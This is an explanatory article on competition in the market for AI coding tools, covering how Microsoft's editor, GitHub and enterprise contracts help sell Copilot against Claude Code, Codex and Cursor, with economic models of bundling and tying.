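# Distribution and Product Quality in the Market for AI Coding Tools

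## What are AI coding tools, and which sellers already own a developer platform?

AI coding tools are programs that use a language model to write, change, explain or check software. The first widely used one, GitHub Copilot, completed lines of code as a programmer typed. Current tools can start from a sentence describing a bug, search the whole project for the cause, fix it and run the tests. JetBrains, which sells such tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least once a week in May–July 2026.

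Some sellers already supplied products that developers used every day, long before language models arrived. Microsoft owned a popular code editor, the website where many teams keep their code, and the office software used at many firms, so it could offer Copilot to developers at little extra cost. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Code, had none of these and needed developers to install something new. Economists have long disagreed about how far a head start like Microsoft's can carry a software product that is no better than its rivals, or worse. AI coding tools provide evidence for both sides, since Copilot led the market and then lost its lead in use, but has stayed stronger in large companies.

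### Editors, code hosts and pull requests

Developers write code in an editor, a program somewhat like a word processor. An integrated development environment (IDE) is an editor that also has a debugger for tracing faults, a way to run tests and usually a terminal, a window for typing commands to the computer. Microsoft makes Visual Studio Code (VS Code), and JetBrains makes IntelliJ IDEA, PyCharm and several others. Extensions add functions to an editor, such as support for another programming language or an AI assistant. Developers mostly get them from an online marketplace that the editor's maker runs.

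A code host keeps a project's files, and the history of changes to them, on a server that the whole team can reach. The largest is GitHub, which Microsoft has owned since 2018; GitLab competes with it. Developers on a team normally work on a branch, a line of changes separate from the main version of the project, and then open a pull request, which proposes merging the branch into the main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, colleagues then discuss the changes line by line, automated checks test the code and scan it for security faults, and a "merge box" shows what is still blocking the merge. Coding agents now open pull requests too, so teams also use the code host to review AI-written code.

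### From completing lines to finishing tasks

Inline completion came first. As the developer types, the tool suggests the rest of the line or the next few lines, which the developer can accept with a keystroke. GitHub has since added suggestions that predict both the location and the content of the developer's next edit. These features work inside the editor because they have to react to typing.

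Chat in the editor lets a developer ask about the code in ordinary language or request a change to one passage, while still directing each step. The chat appears beside the open file and can draw on the rest of the project, so the developer doesn't have to copy code to and from a separate chatbot.

A coding agent carries out the steps between a developer's request and their review of the finished changes. Microsoft's *Build with AI in VS Code* gives the example of fixing a failing test. The agent finds the test, reads the related code, edits the files, runs the tests, and revises its changes if the results show a problem. The developer then reviews the changes and decides which to keep. Unlike a chatbot that can only answer programming questions, an agent can detect that its first attempt failed and try again without anyone pasting in the error message.

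An agent can run in the editor, in a terminal or in the cloud. In the editor, Copilot's agent mode picks the files to change and submits its edits and commands for the developer's approval. In a terminal, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Copilot's command-line version do similar work from typed instructions, whichever editor the developer uses. A cloud agent runs on remote computers, so it can work on a task and open a pull request while the developer's laptop is closed. Terminals matter for competition because they let a company without its own editor reach developers without depending on a company that has one.

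The model usually runs elsewhere, so an agent may edit files on a laptop while it sends requests to a model on a distant server. Microsoft uses "harness" to mean the software that connects the two, gives the model its tools and manages the session. A seller can build the harness and buy the model from another company, as GitHub did with OpenAI's models when it launched Copilot. Anthropic and OpenAI make both.

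### Which sellers had a platform already

A platform owner is a company that already supplies developers or their employers with an editor, a code host, rented cloud computing or an office suite. A standalone tool is one that the buyer adopts separately from the existing editor or suite. A lab tool is a standalone tool made by the AI lab that developed the underlying model. An independent tool is a standalone tool made by a company that neither owns a platform nor develops a leading model.

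| Group | Company or project | AI coding tools | What buyers may already have from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform owners | Microsoft | GitHub Copilot | VS Code, GitHub, Microsoft 365, Azure cloud |
| | JetBrains | JetBrains AI, Junie | IntelliJ IDEA, PyCharm and other editors |
| | Google | Gemini Code Assist, Antigravity | Google Cloud, Google Workspace |
| | Amazon | Amazon Q Developer, Kiro | Amazon Web Services cloud |
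| Independent tools | Cognition | Devin Desktop (formerly Windsurf) | Little outside AI coding |
| | Cline | Cline | Little outside AI coding |
| | OpenCode | OpenCode | Little outside AI coding |
| Lab tools | Anthropic | Claude Code | Claude subscriptions |
| | OpenAI | Codex | ChatGPT accounts |
| | SpaceX | Cursor (independent until August 2026) | Grok, its own AI model |

Amazon has an enormous cloud business but, unlike some other platform owners, had no widely used editor, so it offered Q Developer as a plugin for VS Code, Visual Studio, Eclipse and the JetBrains editors. The *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* (2026) sets April 30, 2027 as the end of support for those plugins and their paid subscriptions, and directs customers to Kiro, Amazon's own editor and command-line tool. Developers who switch to Kiro have to change their working environment, much as they would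 for a tool from a company they don't already use.

Google develops the Gemini models, as a lab does, and also supplies employers with a cloud and an office suite. It belongs with the platform owners because those customer relationships are the advantage at issue, but its two coding products depend on them to different degrees. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, the Code Assist extensions stopped working for individual accounts on June 18, 2026. Those users can move to Antigravity, while companies with Standard or Enterprise subscriptions keep Code Assist. A firm that buys Code Assist from its cloud provider is therefore using an existing relationship, whereas an individual's decision to download Antigravity is much closer to choosing Claude Code.

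Anysphere built Cursor as a fork of VS Code, meaning a modified copy of the editor's open-source code. Cursor thus had its own editor, but developers had to leave the one they already used to get its AI. *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) reports that SpaceX acquired Cursor on August 14, 2026. SpaceX also owns Elon Musk's AI business, which develops the Grok models, so Cursor has been a lab tool since that date. It doesn't fit that category neatly, because its customers had long used it with models from other developers, including OpenAI. Figures from before the acquisition describe an independent company.

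Whether Claude Code and Codex are standalone tools depends on who is buying. A company that runs on Microsoft 365 and GitHub would need a new supplier and a new contract to use Claude Code. A company that already pays for Claude may need neither, since Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Team or Enterprise plan* lists the tool as part of every Team seat. Codex comes with every ChatGPT plan, including the free one, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, although the version that runs in OpenAI's cloud requires an eligible paid account. Both labs therefore have their own distribution, through chatbots rather than editors or office suites, so a contest between Copilot and Codex can't cleanly separate the effect of distribution from that of product quality.

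### From Copilot's preview to late 2026

GitHub previewed Copilot in 2021. Cursor's founders started their company in 2022, according to the investment research firm Sacra (*Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, 2026), and launched their assistant in 2023. In 2024, Copilot and ChatGPT still drew more mentions than all other tools combined in a survey from the engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, as Orosz recalls in *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools* (2026). Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, in 2025. OpenAI notes in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* that it brought its own agent, Codex, to the terminal in April of that year and to the web in May. By mid-2026, nearly twice as many developers used Claude Code at work as used Copilot. Meanwhile, Amazon was moving customers to Kiro and Google was moving them to Antigravity. SpaceX took over Cursor in August.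 By late 2026, Microsoft offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in VS Code as alternatives to Copilot's.

### The vocabulary of reach

Bundling means selling two or more products together, often for less than they would cost separately. A Claude subscription is a bundle. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan* describes one payment that covers both the general chatbot and the coding tool, which share usage limits. The limits exist because every answer from a model uses computing time, and this inference cost grows with use. Older software bundles did not have this problem, since another copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing.

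Tying is stricter, since the seller supplies one product only to buyers who also take another. Microsoft's extension marketplace works roughly like this, because its full range is available only to people who use Microsoft's editor. Posit, which makes data science software, tells customers using a version built from the editor's open-source code that the marketplace's terms of service limit access to Microsoft products. Those customers have to use a different marketplace, which had no equivalent of the Copilot extension.

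A default is the option a user gets without choosing. Copilot is built into VS Code, so users don't have to install an extension, according to Microsoft's *Configure GitHub Copilot settings in Visual Studio Code*. Users can still choose something else, and defaults work mostly because people don't think about them. That inattention can also hurt the seller. Orosz interviewed a European software company with 150 engineers where Copilot's default model was ten months old. Many developers there didn't know whether they could change it, and they found the tool underwhelming.

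A switching cost is what a buyer spends in money, time and risk to move to another product, excluding that product's price. Another company Orosz describes, a cloud infrastructure firm with 300 engineers, began with Copilot because it was already a Microsoft 365 customer and the purchase was easy. Its move to Cursor "took forever". Some of that delay came from executives who balked at Cursor's higher price, which is not a switching cost. Orosz also describes security reviews, compliance rules and budget approvals at companies of this size, and these are switching costs. The technical work of moving can be small by comparison. Teams often write a file of project instructions for their agent, and Anthropic's *Get started* notes that Claude Code can read one that a team wrote for other agents.

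Multi-homing means using several competing products at once. A logistics startup with five engineers told Orosz that it developed with both Claude Code and Cursor. Multi-homing weakens the advantage of being the default, because developers can try a rival without giving up the tool that came with their editor. It also makes a market leader harder to identify. Shares of use, the percentages of developers who use each tool, can add up to more than 100% when people use two or three. A tool's share of spending, the percentage of money that goes to it, can differ greatly from its share of use. The European company paid for a Copilot subscription for anyone who asked, while a senior engineer there was sure that some colleagues were paying for unapproved tools themselves.

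Foreclosure, a serious charge in competition law, means denying rivals the customers or inputs they need to compete effectively. A code host could attempt it by letting only its own agent open pull requests. GitHub has not done so, and allows third-party agents to work alongside Copilot's. The developer of a leading model could attempt it by refusing to sell that model to a competing tool. A rival harmed by either tactic is not foreclosed if it can still compete by finding enough other customers or another model about as good.

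### Reach against quality

Whether a seller's reach outweighs a better product must depend partly on who chooses the tool. Orosz found that in small firms developers try a tool for about two weeks and keep what they like, while in companies with 150 engineers or more an existing supplier relationship may determine the choice before any developer has an opinion. People within a company can also disagree about which product is better. An engineer may care most about how often the agent gets a repair right, while a security department may care most about whether the seller has passed an audit.

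A tool can also gain wide distribution because it is good. When SpaceX set out to buy Cursor, it cited the tool's "distribution to expert software engineers", which WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) lists among the deal's likely attractions. Cursor had attracted those engineers without an older editor or office suite to sell through. The success of widely distributed tools therefore does little by itself to show that distribution caused it, since the distribution may be a result of quality. Better evidence comes from cases where a platform owner's customers could get a tool they liked better, and either stayed with the one they had been given or made the effort to switch.

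## How does owning an editor, a code host or an office suite help sell an AI coding tool?

A platform owner can offer developers an AI tool through the editor they work in, the extensions that editor accepts, the site that hosts their code, and the contracts their employer has already signed. A built-in tool saves a developer a few minutes of searching and installing, while an existing contract can save a company months of reviews and negotiation. Microsoft has all of these channels, and most of the evidence concerns its products.

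### The editor

Microsoft released VS Code in 2015 as a free editor and soon published most of its source code for anyone to reuse. The Eclipse Foundation, which promotes a competing editor platform, credits the open code and an active community for VS Code's quick growth. Microsoft kept control of the official version, the brand, the extension marketplace and several important features. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), which let respondents name several editors, 75.9% used VS Code. Visual Studio, Microsoft's older IDE, came second with 29%, and IntelliJ IDEA had 27.1%. Visual Studio Magazine (2025) noted that 18% named Cursor.

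Copilot started as an extension that most developers had to find, install and pay for. GitHub removed the payment requirement in December 2024. *Announcing a free GitHub Copilot for VS Code* (Holland, 2024) announced the change with the words "No trial. No subscription. No credit card required." Users needed only a GitHub account, and GitHub had just passed 150 million developers. Microsoft built Copilot's chat extension into VS Code in April 2026, according to the technology news site Neowin.

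A developer who has heard that another tool is better will gladly spend five minutes installing it. Being the default works best on people with no strong preference, who may also be the least willing to pay. It seems to make a tool familiar more reliably than it gets people to use it. In mid-2026, JetBrains found that 79% of developers had heard of Copilot but only 21% used it.

The free plan gave developers time to form a habit. It allowed 2,000 completions a month, about 80 per working day by Holland's calculation, but only 50 chat messages, or roughly two per working day. A developer could therefore rely on it for finishing lines of code but would soon run out of chat messages, which gave them a reason to upgrade even if no salesperson contacted them. GitHub still offers 2,000 free completions a month and now meters other features with credits.

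Free users cost GitHub money, though, because it pays to run the models they use. In spring 2026, as it prepared to charge by usage, GitHub (2026) temporarily changed its free and other individual plans. It also stopped letting companies buy Copilot Business online without going through its sales staff. GitHub said these changes were meant to protect reliability and performance. Evidently, a popular editor can bring an AI service more demand than its computers can easily handle.

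The editor's owner also decides how much an assistant can do there, because an extension has to work through the interface that the editor provides. The Eclipse Foundation notes that companies building on a copy of VS Code can change parts of the editor that extensions can't, and Microsoft can do the same with the original. GitHub (2026) announced in its notes on the spring 2026 releases that agents could read and write in any open terminal and that users could share browser tabs with agents. However, Microsoft doesn't reserve the editor for its own agent. Developers have been able to run Anthropic's agent in VS Code through a Copilot subscription since January 2026, according to GitHub (2026).

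A popular editor also gives its owner time to catch up. The Pragmatic Engineer (2025) repeated an earlier warning that many tools loved by early adopters never become mainstream, often because established sellers adapt before newcomers take many customers. Developers who stay with VS Code for its debugger or extensions come across Copilot's improvements without looking for them. The seller of a standalone tool that disappointed someone a year ago has to persuade that person to install it again.

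### Extensions and the copies of VS Code

Anyone may copy VS Code's open-source code, as Cursor's makers did, but the copy doesn't come with the right to use Microsoft's extension marketplace. The marketplace's terms let people install and use its extensions only in listed Microsoft products, such as VS Code, Visual Studio and GitHub Codespaces (Microsoft, 2025). This restriction also covers extensions that other companies wrote, although those companies can publish them elsewhere too.

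The licences for Microsoft's closed-source extensions also restrict their use. The licence for C# Dev Kit and its family of extensions, for example, permits their use only in VS Code and certain other Microsoft and GitHub products. A Cursor user who got a copy from another website would still break the licence by using it in Cursor.

For years Microsoft did little to enforce such a clause in its C/C++ extension, which helps programmers complete and debug code in those two languages. The clause dated from 2020, according to the Eclipse Foundation. Microsoft began enforcing it in April 2025, and new releases of the extension stopped working in Cursor and other editors derived from VS Code. In the forum thread *[SOLVED] C/C++ Extension*, users posted an error message that listed the Microsoft products in which they could still use the extension. One user got it working again by returning to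 an older version.

A member of Cursor's team replied in the thread that Microsoft's extensions for Python, C# and remote access had the same problem. Cursor promised to build open-source replacements into its next version. It later announced in *Extension Marketplace Changes* that the editor would get its extensions from Open VSX, and that the company would maintain its own versions of many popular ones.

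Open VSX is a public registry of extensions for editors that can't use Microsoft's marketplace. *Open VSX and software sovereignty in the era of AI-driven developer tools*, from the Eclipse Foundation, which runs the registry, argues that whoever controls an extension marketplace can determine whether competing editors can operate independently. The foundation has an interest in that argument, but the dependence is real, since most editors derived from VS Code use Open VSX by default, according to the analyst firm RedMonk. The registry nearly shut down for lack of money in 2023. It now handles over 300 million downloads a month and has Amazon's cloud division and Cursor as sponsors, according to Briefly's *AWS backs Open VSX as Rust survey shows VS Code decline*.

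One Cursor customer complained that Open VSX, the replacement for Microsoft's marketplace, lacked many extensions and that its copy of Microsoft's database extension was five years old. To get a working setup, this customer installed Cursor's replacement extensions, switched the editor to Microsoft's marketplace for everything else, and repeated these steps whenever the extensions needed updating. Another customer found that Cursor's substitute for a Microsoft extension lacked some of the original's features. Cursor also had to spend engineering time on work that didn't improve its AI.

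These rules tie extensions to Microsoft's editor, which hurts companies that want developers to replace it. They do little against terminal tools such as Claude Code and Codex, whose users can keep VS Code and all its extensions. They also didn't stop Cursor, which SpaceX bought for $60 billion, 16 months after Microsoft blocked the C/C++ extension. Cursor probably has fewer C++ and C# programmers because of the rules, since those programmers would lose the most by switching.

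### The code host

An agent needs a task, code to work on and a place to submit the result, and GitHub can supply all three. Teams record bugs and requests on GitHub as "issues", which they can assign to Copilot's cloud agent much as they would to a colleague. Copilot can also review pull requests, including those that other agents wrote. A team that uses Copilot doesn't have to give another company access to its project files and history, or follow the work on another website.

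Microsoft has connected this service closely to its editor. Its release notes, *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025), describe how it moved the cloud agent from a separate pull-request extension into Copilot's chat, so that developers could manage remote work where they already asked questions. By spring 2026, Copilot could also search for text across an organisation's repositories on GitHub, which helps when a change to one project might break another.

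A code host can earn money from an agent's work in more than one way. Copilot's code reviews use both AI credits and paid minutes on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running tests and other automated jobs. A company that sold only a review tool would not be paid for those minutes.

Competing agents can do much of the same work as a code host's own agent once an administrator gives them access. An engineer at a startup told Orosz that the company's small changes went from Cursor's cloud agents to GitHub and then into the live product, without anyone downloading the code. The same startup reviewed code with a tool from Greptile, and other companies in Orosz's article used CodeRabbit or Graphite. A team at a large financial technology company compared Copilot, Claude and Cursor on about 50 pull requests, scoring about 450 review comments. It found Cursor the most precise, Claude the most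 balanced and Copilot the most focused on quality. Copilot's integration with GitHub gave it no clear lead in that comparison.

Some of GitHub's customers can't use this channel because GitHub doesn't offer Copilot for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of its product that companies run on machines they control. Companies often choose that version because they are especially careful with their code, and they might have welcomed an AI tool from a supplier they already trusted.

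### The company contract

Several departments in a large company may review a software purchase, and an existing supplier has usually dealt with all of them before. Security staff check how the supplier stores data and, if the product is an agent, which commands the agent can run. They often require single sign-on, which lets employees use their company login and lets the company cut off access when someone leaves. Lawyers may want an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal costs, such as those from a claim that AI-written code infringes a copyright.

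Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all offer business customers single sign-on and some form of indemnity. A buyer can get both from a newcomer, but has to read the terms and connect the systems. A Microsoft customer may have done most of this years earlier for email and cloud computing.

At the European company where many developers didn't know how to change Copilot's model, managers couldn't approve any new tool for six months. Legal and IT staff were deadlocked, partly over the EU's AI Act, and the budget covered only Copilot, at $19 a month. At a listed company with 700 engineers, the head of developer productivity told Orosz that security was the biggest hurdle. Young companies that make developer tools tend to put off compliance until they have raised a lot of investment.

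Most developers don't work for companies like these. In Stack Overflow's latest survey (2026), 14% of respondents worked for organisations with at least 10,000 employees. About 45% worked alone or for employers with fewer than 100 people, where one person may choose the tool and pay for it by card.

#### Buying for 5,000 developers

An imaginary firm uses Microsoft 365, keeps its code on GitHub's cloud service, and wants an AI coding tool for its 5,000 developers. The table compares the steps it might have to take to buy Copilot with those for a tool from a company it has never dealt with.

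| Step | Buying Copilot | Buying from a new supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the supplier | Use the existing approval | Check the company's finances, ownership and audits |
| Agree terms | Add Copilot to an existing agreement | Negotiate data use, liability, indemnity and payment |
| Review security | Assess what Copilot does with code and commands | Assess the supplier's systems as well as the tool |
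| Approve the budget | Justify the price of the seats | Justify the price, and explain why Copilot isn't enough |
| Set up logins | Use existing GitHub accounts | Connect the company's login system and create accounts |
| Give access to code | Choose which teams may use Copilot | Approve the supplier's access to repositories |
| Test the tool | Run a trial with a few teams | Run a trial, often against Copilot |
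| Roll it out | Assign seats and set rules in familiar software | Install the tool, set new rules and train support staff |

Companies still have to review Copilot, since an agent that can edit files and run commands raises questions that email didn't, but they can answer those questions with fewer people involved. GitHub explains that the person who administers a company's GitHub account chooses a Copilot plan for each organisation within it. According to GitHub (2026), administrators can limit which websites agents may reach and apply Copilot settings from a file, even on computers outside the company's device management system.

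At $19 per seat, Copilot Business would cost the firm $95,000 a month for 5,000 seats, before any extra usage. In early 2026 a principal engineer at a cloud infrastructure company told Orosz that Cursor cost about $65 per developer per month and Claude's team plan about $150, which would come to $325,000 and $750,000 a month for the firm. The firm would need a reason to pay these higher prices even if the purchase involved no paperwork, so Copilot's existing contract doesn't account for all of its advantage.

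The paperwork is cheap for a firm this large. If reviewing and negotiating with the new supplier took $500,000 of staff time, that would be $100 per developer, less than one month of the Claude plan. A delay could cost much more. If approval took six months longer than for Copilot, the firm would lose 2,500 developer-years of use. If the new tool made developers 1% more productive than Copilot did, that delay would waste the equivalent of 25 developer-years of work.

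By this arithmetic, a large firm should put up with the trouble of buying a better tool and try to do it quickly. But it is hard to prove that a tool is 1% better, or even 10%. Every company in Orosz's article struggled to measure what its AI tools achieved. Managers can see the higher price and the security risk on paper, but they rely on what developers tell them to judge the benefit. This may help explain the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's finding that large firms tend to prefer established suppliers.

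A determined executive can shorten the process. At Wealthsimple, a Canadian financial company with around 600 engineers, the chief technology officer pushed through the adoption of Claude Code, based on personal conviction and usage data. A travel company with 800 engineers introduced Copilot first and a year later was considering replacing it with Claude Code. Once a newcomer has passed the reviews, it is also an existing supplier, so its next sale to the same customer should be easier.

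### Is GitHub Copilot part of Microsoft 365?

Microsoft does sell an office bundle with AI in it. Microsoft 365 E7 costs $99 per user per month, which Microsoft says is less than its parts would cost separately. Gilbane, a site that covers business software, repeats Microsoft's list of those parts:

- Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work
- Microsoft 365 E5, a suite of office and security software
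- Entra Suite, which controls who can reach the company's systems
- Agent 365, which supervises AI agents

GitHub Copilot is a separate product, despite the shared name, and E7 doesn't include it. Neither does E5, the smaller suite contained in E7. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, organisations buy Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise and then assign seats to their developers. If the imaginary firm bought E7 for its 5,000 developers, it would pay $495,000 a month for the suite and another $95,000 for GitHub Copilot.

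The paid product is therefore easier for Microsoft's customers to buy, but it doesn't come with their office software. Once a standalone seller has passed a security review and signed a contract, it competes with Microsoft on much the same terms. If E7 included GitHub Copilot, a competitor would have to persuade customers to pay for a kind of tool they already had. Only the limited free version is bundled now, with an editor that is also free.

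Microsoft offers a prepaid plan that companies can spend on GitHub and several of its AI and data products, according to its announcement to sales partners. A manager with prepaid money left at the end of the year may regard a GitHub product as free, even though the company has already paid for it. Spending commitments can sometimes help competitors too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds, so a company can use money it has committed to a cloud provider to run Claude Code.

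### JetBrains, Google and Amazon

JetBrains has loyal users in its editors but no large code host, cloud or office suite to sell through. Owning the editor hasn't stopped its users from choosing Microsoft's Copilot. JetBrains found that 39% of Copilot users ran it in a JetBrains editor, sometimes alongside other editors. Those developers had to add Copilot to an editor whose maker sells a competing assistant, so Copilot's place as the built-in default in VS Code can't explain why they used it in a JetBrains editor.

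Google and Amazon have cloud contracts that should help with procurement, but neither has an editor as popular as IntelliJ IDEA. Google built Antigravity and Amazon built Kiro from VS Code's source code, so both face the same limits on extensions as Cursor. Despite its size, Amazon needs a shared alternative to Microsoft's marketplace, which helps explain why it sponsors Open VSX.

All of these companies also employ many developers, whom they can encourage or require to use their own tools. This gives a new product experienced testers who regularly report problems. It can also inflate a tool's usage share in surveys that include the maker's staff. If an engineer uses Kiro because they work at Amazon, that is weak evidence of what other companies would choose.

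## When can a bundled product beat a better one?

A worse product can win if it is cheap enough and leaving it is troublesome enough. A firm with a bundled coding tool should replace it only if the gain in value exceeds the difference in price plus the switching cost:

rival's value − bundled tool's value > rival's price − bundled tool's price + switching cost

In an invented example, a bundled tool is worth $60 a month per developer to a firm and adds nothing to its bill. A rival is worth $90 and costs $40. Switching adds another $10 a month, which could be a single cost of $120 spread over a year. The firm would gain $30 of value for $50, so it keeps the worse tool. If the rival were worth $200, the firm would gain $140 for the same $50 and should switch. The two choices are equal when the rival is worth $110.

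The bundled tool's advantage here comes largely from being free. If it cost $19, as Copilot Business does, the firm would save that amount by dropping it, and the net cost of switching would fall from $50 to $31. The rival worth $90 would then lose by only a dollar. The values in the rule are also the decision-maker's own estimates. If developers expect a gain of $140 but their manager believes only a third of it, about $47, the manager will keep the free tool because the gain is less than the $50 cost of switching.

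A firm can also add the rival and keep the tool it has. That makes sense if the extra value of having both exceeds the rival's price plus the cost of setting it up:

value of both − bundled tool's value > rival's price + setup cost

Suppose the bundled tool is good at completing lines and the rival at longer tasks, so that together they are worth $115. Adding the rival then gives the firm $55 of extra value for $45, including a $5 setup cost, so the firm should add it and keep the bundled tool. If the rival did everything the bundled tool did, the pair would be worth only $90, and the firm would keep just the bundled tool. Dropping a free tool saves nothing, so a firm may leave it installed long after its developers have moved to something else.

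The rival can respond by cutting its price. Below $20, the $90 tool would win as a replacement, but if it costs $25 a month to run, its maker can't charge that little for long. The platform owner has running costs too, so it needs some reason to give its tool away.

### One monopoly profit, or more?

US courts long held that a company with a monopoly in one product could use tying to gain a second monopoly. Critics associated with the University of Chicago replied that the company would gain nothing by doing so. *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) sets out the Chicago argument and shows where it fails. The paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1990 and remains the starting point for most later work.

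To illustrate the Chicago argument, suppose one company has the only office suite, which is worth $50 a month to every customer. Many other companies sell a coding tool at cost, for $20 a month. The monopolist can charge $50 for the suite alone. If it sells only a bundle of the suite and an equally good coding tool, it can charge at most $70, because customers can get the tool elsewhere for $20. It collects $20 more and spends $20 more, so its profit is the same.

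Bundling a worse tool would reduce the monopolist's profit. If its tool cost just as much to run but was worth $10 less to customers, they would pay only $60 for the bundle, and the company would make $10 less than by selling the suite alone.

Richard Posner, one of the Chicago critics, made the same point about products that customers use together. In an example that Whinston quotes, a customer will pay $1 for a computation that takes one second of computer time and ten punch cards. Cards sell for 1 cent each on the open market, so the owner of the only computer can charge 90 cents for the second. The owner could instead make customers buy its cards at 10 cents each, but would then have to give the computer time away.

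The argument assumes that the second product comes from competitive sellers whose cost per unit is the same at any volume. These sellers have no profit to lose, and a smaller one is as efficient as a larger one, so tying can't drive them out. Makers of coding tools, by contrast, have to pay engineers and salespeople before they earn anything, and they need enough customers to cover those fixed costs.

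Whinston's model includes a rival with fixed costs. Before the rival decides whether to stay in the market, the monopolist commits to selling its monopoly product only in a bundle. Whenever it loses a sale of the bundle, it also loses its profit on the monopoly product, so it has a reason to cut prices further than it would if it sold the two products separately. The rival's profits fall, and it leaves if they no longer cover its fixed costs. Whinston calls this "strategic foreclosure".

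In Whinston's simplest example, customers see no difference between the two competing products, but the rival can make its version more cheaply. The rival gets every customer when the monopolist sells its products separately, but none when the monopolist commits to selling them only as a bundle, provided the monopolist's profit margin on the monopoly product is larger than the rival's cost advantage.

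A quality advantage works in much the same way, as long as each customer uses only one coding tool. Suppose the $50 suite costs $10 to supply, leaving a $40 margin, and each coding tool costs $20 to run. The table shows how much better off a customer would be if each seller cut its price to cost.

| Customer's choice | Value | Lowest price | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite with the bundled tool worth $60 | $110 | $30 | $80 |
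| Rival tool worth $90, without the suite | $90 | $20 | $70 |
| Rival tool worth $200, without the suite | $200 | $20 | $180 |

The bundle beats the $90 tool because the suite's $40 margin is larger than the $30 gap in quality. It loses to the $200 tool because that gap is $140. If the only rival is the $90 tool and its maker gives up, the monopolist can raise the price of the bundle from $30 to as much as $110.

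The strategy is risky for the monopolist because, in this version of the model, it earns less from the bundle than from separate sales if the rival stays. It would therefore commit to the bundle only if it expected the rival to leave. The rival must also believe that the commitment will last. Product design can make the commitment believable, and Whinston cites an accusation that IBM built more memory into its processors to shut out companies selling add-on memory. A price list is much easier to change. If Microsoft added GitHub Copilot to its E7 office bundle, it could remove it the following year, and a competitor with enough cash could wait for that to happen.

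Customers also differ in how much they want the monopoly product. Whinston shows that a bundle can raise the rival's profits if enough customers have little use for the monopoly product. A freelance developer who doesn't need an office suite, for instance, won't choose a coding tool to get one.

The result is different when products are useful only together. If another company improves its part, customers will pay more for the whole, so the owner of an indispensable part can raise its own price and has no reason to drive that company out. Whinston finds that the owner does have a reason if customers have a worse substitute for its part, or if the other part is useful on its own. Code editors meet both conditions, because developers can choose another editor or run an agent in a terminal. Microsoft also gives VS Code away, so it can't profit from a better outside agent by raising the editor's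 price.

Kühn, Stillman and Caffarra (2004), in *Economic Theories of Bundling and their Policy Implications in Abuse Cases*, consider Whinston's model a weak basis for legal action. If the rival's fixed costs aren't high enough to make it leave the market, customers just get lower prices, and a regulator would have to prove that the bundler knew how high those costs were. Their doubts are more persuasive because they had advised a technology trade group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), when it opposed Microsoft in a European bundling case, and the theory might have helped that side.

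### Keeping later competitors out

A monopolist may accept lower profits today to stop an add-on from becoming a competitor. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) models a company that uses tying to protect its existing monopoly. In the model, a rival first makes a product that works with the monopolist's, and sales of that product help justify developing a replacement for the monopoly product later.

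Suppose a rival would have to spend $50 million on an add-on and then $100 million on a full replacement. It expects to earn $40 million from the add-on in the first period and $130 million from the complete system in the second, so its total earnings of $170 million would cover its costs of $150 million. If the monopolist ties its own add-on to its main product, the rival can't earn the first $40 million. The remaining $130 million wouldn't cover its costs, so it builds neither product. Customers miss out on a better add-on at first and a competing system later.

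This protection reduces the monopolist's first-period profit, because a better add-on would have made its main product more valuable. Giving up that profit makes sense only if the add-on is likely to lead to a replacement for the main product. A coding agent could lead to one. It may start as an addition to an editor, but a developer who hands whole tasks to it spends less time editing and has less need for a particular editor.

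Carlton and Waldman also show how a monopolist can use tying to move into a newly emerging market. Their results depend on entry costs and on network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. Kühn and colleagues object that the first of these models works only for particular combinations of demand and investment costs, which nobody could verify in practice. They find the general idea more convincing for software because outside programmers tend to write applications for the system with the most users, so a rival that loses sales now can end up with fewer applications later.

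#### A rival with only one product

*Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (Nalebuff, 2004) models a company that sells two products and faces a rival that can make only one of them. *Does Economics Provide a Reliable Guide to Regulating Commodity Bundling by Firms?* (Kobayashi, 2005) works through the model with values from 0 to 1, which are easier to follow as dollar amounts.

Each customer values each product at between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. The value they place on one product is unrelated to the value they place on the other. Neither product costs anything to supply, but the rival has to pay a fixed cost to enter. The established company sets its prices first and can't change them afterwards.

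When the two products are sold separately, each earns the most at a price of $50. Half of the potential customers buy at that price, so each product brings in $25 per potential customer, and the two together bring in $50. A rival that enters one market can charge slightly less than $50 and take nearly all of that product's $25.

Now suppose the company sells the two products only as a bundle for $100. Half of the customers value the pair at more than $100, so it still earns $50 per potential customer. But a rival that charges $50 for one product attracts only people who value that product at more than $50 and the other at less than $50. They make up a quarter of all customers, so the rival's demand has halved. The rival can earn a little more by charging about $33.

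| Established company's offer | Its revenue if nobody enters | Most the rival could earn, before its entry cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each product at $50 | $50.00 | Just under $25.00 |
| Both products for $100 | $50.00 | $14.80 |
| Both products for $80 | $54.40 | $10.50 |

*All amounts are per potential customer.*

If entry costs $20 per potential customer, the rival would enter against separate products but stay out against either bundle. The company wouldn't regret bundling even if the rival did enter. If the rival charged $33 against the $100 bundle, the company would still earn about $27.80, compared with $25 from selling the products separately. *On Bundling and Entry Deterrence* also distinguishes Whinston's and Carlton and Waldman's models, which assume that the company can commit to a bundle, from Nalebuff's, which doesn't.

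The figures also show why Nalebuff puts more weight on keeping rivals out than on the older explanation that bundles let a monopolist charge customers closer to what they are willing to pay. With no rival, moving from separate prices to the $80 bundle raises revenue by only $4.40, whereas losing one of the two markets would cost the company $25.

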